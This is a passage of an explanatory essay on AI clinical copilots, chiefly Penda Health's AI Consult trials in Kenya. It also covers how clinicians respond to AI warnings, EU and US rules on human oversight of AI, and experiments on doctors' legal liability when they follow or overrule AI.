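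Green appears as a tick and means GPT-4o found no problem. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can click or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though they don't have to change anything. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of an officer who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged the anaemia, and the officer added it to the diagnosis.

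Penda added the green tick because officers were pausing in case a warning was on its way. A tick can look like approval, but independent physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits that ended with a green tick for the diagnosis.

### When to interrupt

In Penda's first version, launched in February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice. Korom and colleagues report that officers did so in only about 60% of visits. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use averaged 21.7% over the first eight months, rising from 4% to 47%, so it probably reached 60% later. The paper also warns that overconfidence limits any system that people have to ask for help, because someone who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to click.

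Automatic warnings avoid this problem but have to come at the right moment. Penda first tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. A check that runs too early flags the absence of things the officer is about to type. In one test version, acknowledging a red warning triggered a check of the next, half-finished field, which could produce another red warning. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* likewise described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart to do something else.

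The threshold for a red warning was just as hard to set. Penda decided that missing vital signs should always trigger one, because a diagnosis depends on them. Early versions also gave red warnings for gaps in the patient's history that few officers would have had time to fill, and for missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Penda relaxed these two rules to limit alert fatigue.

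### The 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Penda and OpenAI then compared 39,849 visits with and without it. (The groups listed in the paper add up to 39,579, so someone probably transposed two digits.) OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the 108 physicians who judged the care.

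These physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had AI Consult. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers visits from March onwards, after officers had a month to get used to the system. The error rates were calculated from the published reductions.

| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
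|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

When two physicians judged the same visit, they agreed about whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they didn't know which group a visit came from, so random disagreement is more likely to have hidden part of a real difference between the groups than to have created a false one.

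A bigger problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. Officers with AI Consult wrote more, typically about 600 characters a visit by the end of the study, compared with 490 for the others. An officer who asks the same questions as a colleague but records more of the answers will seem to make fewer errors. This may partly explain why errors in history-taking fell the most.

The groups also differed in more than the software. In the first month, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. For officers without AI Consult, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown. Penda then improved the system's reliability, gave officers with AI Consult personal coaching and showed them how they ranked against their peers. Their rate of unresolved warnings fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment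 errors was 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% afterwards. A clinic that installs similar software without coaching would probably see a smaller reduction. Its visits may also be longer, since the median time with an officer was 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without.

The evidence of learning comes from the first check of each part of the record. During the trial, the share of visits with at least one red first check fell from 45% to 35% for officers with AI Consult and stayed between 45% and 50% for those without it. The fall also appeared in history-taking, the earliest part of a visit, so advice given earlier in the same visit can't fully explain it. The officers may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned to write notes that GPT-4o is less likely to flag. To tell which, Penda could switch the warnings off for a while and have doctors re-examine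 some of the patients.

### A trial that followed patients for two weeks

The notes improved, but the 2025 study did not establish that patients benefited. In follow-up calls a week later, 3.8% of patients whose officer had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be chance, and only about 40% of patients answered the call.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to measure outcomes properly and published it in *Nature Medicine* as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis, although it had given Penda computing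 credits and technical advice. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged each possible failure. Neither group knew which patients had seen an officer with AI Consult.

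Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. These counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly unfavourable to the software. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, favourable to the software, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

Public accounts of the trial give different figures. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the 2.2% and 2.0% figures. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI Consult group had eight more failures than the group without it. Both correctly add that the difference was not statistically significant.

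### Why the adjusted figure points the other way

An adjustment can reverse a result when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates. In this invented example, patients do better with AI at both clinics but worse overall:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
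| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 28 of 1,400 (2.0%) |

Most of the patients with AI attended the clinic where failure was more common anyway. Comparing patients within each clinic removes that disadvantage.

The real groups were very uneven because the trial randomised officers, who work at different clinics, rather than individual patients. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 585 saw one without it. At Zimmerman the numbers were 1,088 and 401. The statistical model also allowed for differences between individual officers, so a few officers with unusually many failures would have had less influence on the adjusted result than on the raw one.

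The estimates for individual clinics favour AI Consult at 14 of the 16, as we would expect if uneven groups explain the reversal. But the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 favourable estimates are not independent of one another.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate because the raw one ignores where patients were treated, but it is still weak evidence of a benefit. Its confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, and the trial was only large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues also found no sign that AI Consult helped more at night, when officers might be tired, but only 356 visits were at night.

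### Better ratings, but similar prescriptions

The panel of six Kenyan family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes by officers with AI Consult had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness.

More specific measures of care did not improve:

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients with correct antibiotic treatment (or correctly given none) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
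| Malaria prescriptions without a positive test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Those newly diagnosed adults who started treatment | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) |
| Young children assessed and diagnosed with malnutrition | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but some of the groups were small. With about 150 feverish patients in each arm, the trial would probably have missed an improvement in antibiotic treatment of less than about 16 percentage points. The result for high blood pressure is harder to explain by small numbers, since it covers more than 5,000 adults.

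Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents a patient, while GPT-4o cost about 4 cents a patient. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, so it needs confirmation.

### A thousand red warnings

The panel then reviewed 1,000 red warnings and what the officers did about them.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
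| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

91.8% of the warnings were sound or mostly sound, and 4.2% were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified.

These totals give a minimum for under-reliance. Even if the 716 unjustified responses include all 195 cases where the officer followed the advice fully and all 82 warnings that the panel did not rate as sound, that leaves 439 warnings where an officer set aside at least part of sound advice without good reason. The real number is probably much higher, because the panel is unlikely to have criticised many officers for following sound advice.

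Still, sound advice isn't always worth acting on. In the 2025 study, the independent physicians found a diagnostic error in only 46% of visits where the last warning about the diagnosis was red. The figure for treatment was 68%. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR that the recommendations are helpful about half the time but seldom wrong. Officers may also have had reasons they didn't record in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't afford the test. The panel's figure of 71.6% may therefore be too high, although such reasons would have to be very common to account for most of it.

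Officers also accepted bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a review by many of the same researchers of the tool's earlier, on-request version, covered 1,469 records. In 62% of them, officers changed nothing after seeing the advice. The GPT-based advice was actively harmful in 115 cases, and in 67 of those the harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes. But officers completely removed a risk from their original notes in 118 cases. The tool seems to have prevented more harm than it caused, but officers did not reliably tell good advice from bad.

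### Is this alert fatigue?

Doctors have overridden computer warnings for decades. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of the alerts, depending on the study. Reviewers judged 29% to 100% of those overrides appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug safely or the doctor planned to monitor the patient.

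The Kenyan officers ignored a smaller share of warnings outright, but apparently with less justification. Different panels used different criteria, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that false alarms, the usual cause of alert fatigue, can't fully explain why the Kenyan officers ignored warnings.

The number of warnings may matter as well as their quality. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They also accepted fewer reminders when more were repeats for the same patient. But busier clinicians didn't accept fewer, and acceptance of new reminders didn't decline over the following months.

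If the same holds in Kenya, Penda would gain more from cutting repeated warnings than from redesigning the pop-up. One officer complained that AI Consult kept flagging injections even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. The effect of coaching suggests another cause besides fatigue. According to OpenAI, officers often ignored red warnings at first because they didn't realise how important they were. That is easier to fix than fatigue, but someone has to keep coaching new officers as staff come and go.

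### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's announcement that most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial, which supports his point.

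This makes any benefit very hard to detect. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of them, failures would drop from 20 to 17.4 per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, or about 64,000 after allowing for patients who share an officer. Agweyu and colleagues had fewer than 5,000 in each. Even this calculation overstates the software's benefit, since some patients fail to recover despite perfect treatment. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients.

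Fourteen days is also too short to show some benefits. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow warning about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The warning may have been her most valuable of the year, but the boy might well have got through two weeks without it. Treating high blood pressure likewise prevents strokes years later.

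Patients' behaviour can also mislead researchers. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought further care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have felt better looked after when they left with more drugs. Counting further care as a treatment failure could therefore make good prescribing look worse.

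The least comfortable explanation is that the notes improved more than the decisions. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers examined a patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without being told which was which.

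The doctors found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered this by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they caught no more cases of any of the three. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. In 95% of cases, they still said that the feedback had helped them provide better care.

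Academic physicians who had only the records also judged the plans for 59 of the patients. They found that the feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had met those patients found a reduction of about 4 points, which again could have been due to chance.

The academic physicians may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academics had more training and may have better appreciated the long-term benefits of treatment, but the clinic doctors may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the pills.

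Penda could use the same method to find out how much of the improvement in its notes reflects better diagnoses by officers with AI Consult. Having a doctor re-examine a few hundred randomly chosen patients on the day of their visit would cost far less than a trial of 139,000 people.

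## Laws that require a human to oversee the system

Penda's clinical officers had to acknowledge a red warning, but they could then carry on as before. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, will soon require that kind of freedom for uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk. A person must be able to oversee the system while it is running and overrule it. The Act is much less specific about how to tell whether the person does this well.

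### What Article 14 requires

Most of the article concerns providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must design it, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after other safeguards. The provider builds some oversight measures into the product and tells the buyer which others to put in place.

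The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits well enough to notice malfunctions, and to interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, or stop the system safely. The provider must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

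Awareness is a weak safeguard, as the prescribing experiment and the Lahore trial showed. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), also question whether the duty should fall on the provider. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it can't control how many cases an overseer has to get through in an hour.

The Act also doesn't specify how rested the overseer should be, whereas the UN vehicle rules at least set a competent and careful driver as the standard. A hospital could ask a radiologist to check 26 scans an hour at four in the morning and still show that the radiologist is competent, trained and authorized to overrule the software. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the text leaves this open.

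Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification matters because Cymek found that second inspectors searched less when they could see the first inspector's marks.

### When the rules apply

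The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, mainly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The standards bodies had missed an August 2025 deadline, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the first two dates below.

| Type of high-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
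|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

Under the rule in the last row, a private clinic could buy a scan reader in 2027 and use it for years without the maker ever having to comply with Article 14. Most makers update their software, so few products are likely to stay exempt for long, but the rule gives makers a reason to put off a major redesign.

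Many of the systems in earlier sections fall partly or wholly outside the article. Cars, aircraft and ships' equipment have separate safety laws, which are to include matching requirements later, and the 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety. The Siemens tool for finding defective circuit boards may therefore not count as high-risk, unless a faulty board could hurt someone. For medical devices, the Commission can limit particular duties where existing device law protects patients equally well.

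Under the amended Act, the Commission must publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. It must also publish separate guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the Act fits with product safety law. The amendments softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now must take measures to support their learning. Article 26 still requires the overseers of high-risk systems to have training.

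### The American exemption

American law regulates medical software less when a clinician can review its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

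The first condition rules out the mammography, chest X-ray and colonoscopy systems. A tool like CORA, which answers dermatology questions and links to its sources, might qualify.

In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the FDA warned that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, therefore didn't qualify. In January 2026, the agency relaxed a different part of the guidance. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against a tool just for offering a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

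Physicians sometimes gave up a right answer because of CORA's sources, which is evidence against the exemption's assumption that a clinician who can review the reasoning will catch the mistakes. The maker of an exempt tool doesn't have to show the agency any test of clinicians with and without the software, although the tool's safety depends heavily on the clinician.

The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework (Bettelheim, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Axios, 2026). Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how their systems perform after sale. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

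### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He argued that people can't provide the oversight that most of them require, so the policies don't prevent the harm they are meant to prevent. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can justify buying dubious software by pointing to the official who checks it. When the software fails, the official takes the blame instead of the people who chose or built it.

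Green's first claim is too strong if it covers every task. Siemens workers who saw heat maps did better than the AI alone, while those who saw only a score did worse. A law that requires "a human" in both situations does not distinguish a useful check from a harmful one, and this narrower version of Green's complaint is hard to answer.

There is some evidence for his second claim. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that a family in Alabama sued over a death that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities, and that the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The article also reports that Johns Hopkins researchers found people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers explained that people see the operator as controlling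 the technology.

People can have that control in name only. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some groups, software greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

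People with one available action felt less responsible than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, although none of them could have prevented the last crash. An overseer's sense of responsibility is therefore a poor guide to how much control they had. The study measured how volunteers with nothing at stake judged themselves, and a court might judge them differently.

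Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone. A provider could claim that a reject button like this meets Article 14's requirement that people be able to override the system. Faas and colleagues argue that such a pseudo-choice shouldn't satisfy the Act. But they also found that only the group given a single action, and so no real choice, made better decisions than the rest.

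### Can regulators test oversight?

One reply to Green is that oversight is a safeguard like any other, and regulators can require proof that it works. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing an overseer is not enough to show that oversight is effective.

They also describe what an overseer needs. The overseer must receive the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly, and then have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that will work. This list helps diagnose why oversight fails. Penda's officers saw the red warnings and had the authority to act on them, so giving them more authority would have achieved little. Coaching helped, and it dealt with interpretation and willingness.

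A regulator would also have to decide how much to expect of human oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and achieving complementarity. A radiologist might catch a third of an AI's errors but overturn so many of its correct results that the pair does worse than the AI alone. This would be error detection without complementarity, and Article 14 doesn't specify whether that is enough.

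The obvious test is to mix known errors into old cases and count how many the overseers catch and how many correct outputs they reject. If overseers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 250 planted errors, which is a lot for one clinic but manageable for a provider that recruits overseers from many clinics.

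A test of human oversight may not predict what happens on a night shift, when errors are rare and nobody is watching. Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum (2026) discuss this problem in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*. Checklists are cheap but may reveal little about whether oversight works. Experiments cost more, and their results apply mainly to the setting where they were run. Regulators also have to decide when a software update invalidates an earlier test.

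The other reply is that institutions can supervise the human overseers. Laux (2024) proposes designing oversight around "institutionalised distrust", so that overseers must justify their decisions, serve limited terms and answer to someone else. Gaube and colleagues suggest separate layers of oversight. In their example of software that checks brain scans for bleeding, a radiologist corrects individual errors, a senior radiologist audits decisions, a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy, and a compliance officer can order the developer to retrain the AI.

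Extra layers of oversight could add more people who assume that someone else is checking. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that two overseers might each leave the job to the other. But a safety officer who sees results from thousands of patients can spot a recurring failure that individual radiologists would see too rarely to recognise. This would help with a rare tumour that every copy of a program misses, though only after some patients had been harmed.

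Like these critics, Green wants institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed human check works before going ahead. Article 14 could come to mean much the same, because it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". If the Commission's guidelines define that word by measured results, a provider whose overseers fail the test would have to redesign the product or keep it off the market. Green's criticism will apply in full if the guidelines define it by documents and training certificates.

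### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules AI

The power to override an AI system is less useful if using it is legally dangerous. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) examined this legal risk in *Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability for radiologists*. More than 1,300 ordinary adults acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what participants heard about AI.

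| What jurors heard about the brain scan | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI had also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI had also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI had found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the other lawsuit, over a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

An AI that agreed with the radiologist did little to protect them, since the six-point drop from the first row to the second could easily be chance. An AI that disagreed and was right clearly hurt the radiologist's case. Bernstein thinks people assume that AI is perfect, and sympathise more with a doctor who contradicts it once they hear about its errors. That may be true when the two disagree, but in the third row they agreed, and both missed the bleed. Jurors there may have taken the AI's error rate as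 a sign that such bleeds are hard to see.

Bernstein worries that doctors will respond by ordering extra scans. In the earlier calculation for rare problems, only 9 of 108 alarms were right. A radiologist who ordered a follow-up scan for every alarm would avoid nine possible lawsuits at almost no personal expense, but 99 patients would have an unnecessary scan.

A second experiment suggests that reading a scan twice, first without AI and then with it, gives radiologists a partial defence. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports that 282 people considered the same missed bleed, which the AI had again found. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it twice. Jurors may have been impressed by the extra care or by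 the independent first opinion, and the experiment can't show which.

A hospital's lawyers might therefore recommend double reading even if it doesn't reduce mistakes. Reading the images before checking the CAD output didn't seem to protect mammogram readers, and a second reading takes time. But AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, notes that nobody knows whether double reading reduces liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

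### Does following the AI protect a doctor?

Choosing a treatment differs from missing something on a scan because reasonable doctors may disagree about the treatment. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and extended it to Germany. The study included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries.

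All participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected that advice. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

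| Dose given | AI's advice | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Give this dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Give a different dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Give this dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Give the standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints one of these averages as 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

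Among Americans, the AI's support added 0.42 points whether the doctor gave a standard or a non-standard dose. Among German physicians, it made a significant difference only when the dose was non-standard, and among other Germans only when the dose was standard.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors keep their discretion when the AI recommends a non-standard dose, because participants rated accepting and rejecting that advice as about equally reasonable. But the first two rows show that participants judged an American doctor who gave the standard dose to be less reasonable if the AI had advised against it. The AI's disagreement therefore seems to weaken what was once a doctor's best defence, that the treatment was standard.

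The effects are modest, and every average is above the midpoint of the scale. Participants judged a single short story without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors. All of these experiments begin with a harmed patient, so they can't show how often a doctor who defers to AI would be sued, which depends on how often the AI is wrong. Still, every experiment found some penalty for going against the AI, which gives a cautious doctor a reason to defer that is unrelated to the patient.

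### Should the doctor answer for the decision?

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted guidance on AI in 2024. Under this guidance, a physician who uses AI remains responsible for the decision and accountable for any harm. The physician should apply independent judgement and be able to explain why they followed or rejected the AI's advice.

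This gives doctors a reason to check the advice, and patients someone to hold to account. It also requires doctors to exercise the independence that the mock jurors penalised. Doctors are still responsible to the board if they follow wrong advice, even though rejecting correct advice makes them more likely to lose in court.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the US, called for laws that protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. The proposal would make hospitals and other organisations responsible for harmful errors if they require staff to use a particular product. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA brief that likewise gives physicians, developers and health organisations separate responsibilities.

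The AMA has an interest in the outcome, and a broad liability shield could make complacency worse, since a doctor who can't be sued for following the AI has less reason to look for its mistakes. The shield's scope also depends on what "as intended" means. If the instructions require the doctor to verify every result, a developer could argue that any doctor who missed an error wasn't using the product as intended, and the shield would protect almost nobody. Under a fairer rule, the doctor's liability would depend on whether a competent doctor with the same caseload and time could have caught the error, and the hospital would be responsible if the caseload made that impossible.

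The AMA also wants developers to disclose performance data and product limitations. Disclosure would help doctors decide when to overrule a system. It would also give jurors error rates, the kind of information that made jurors more lenient in the brain-bleed case.
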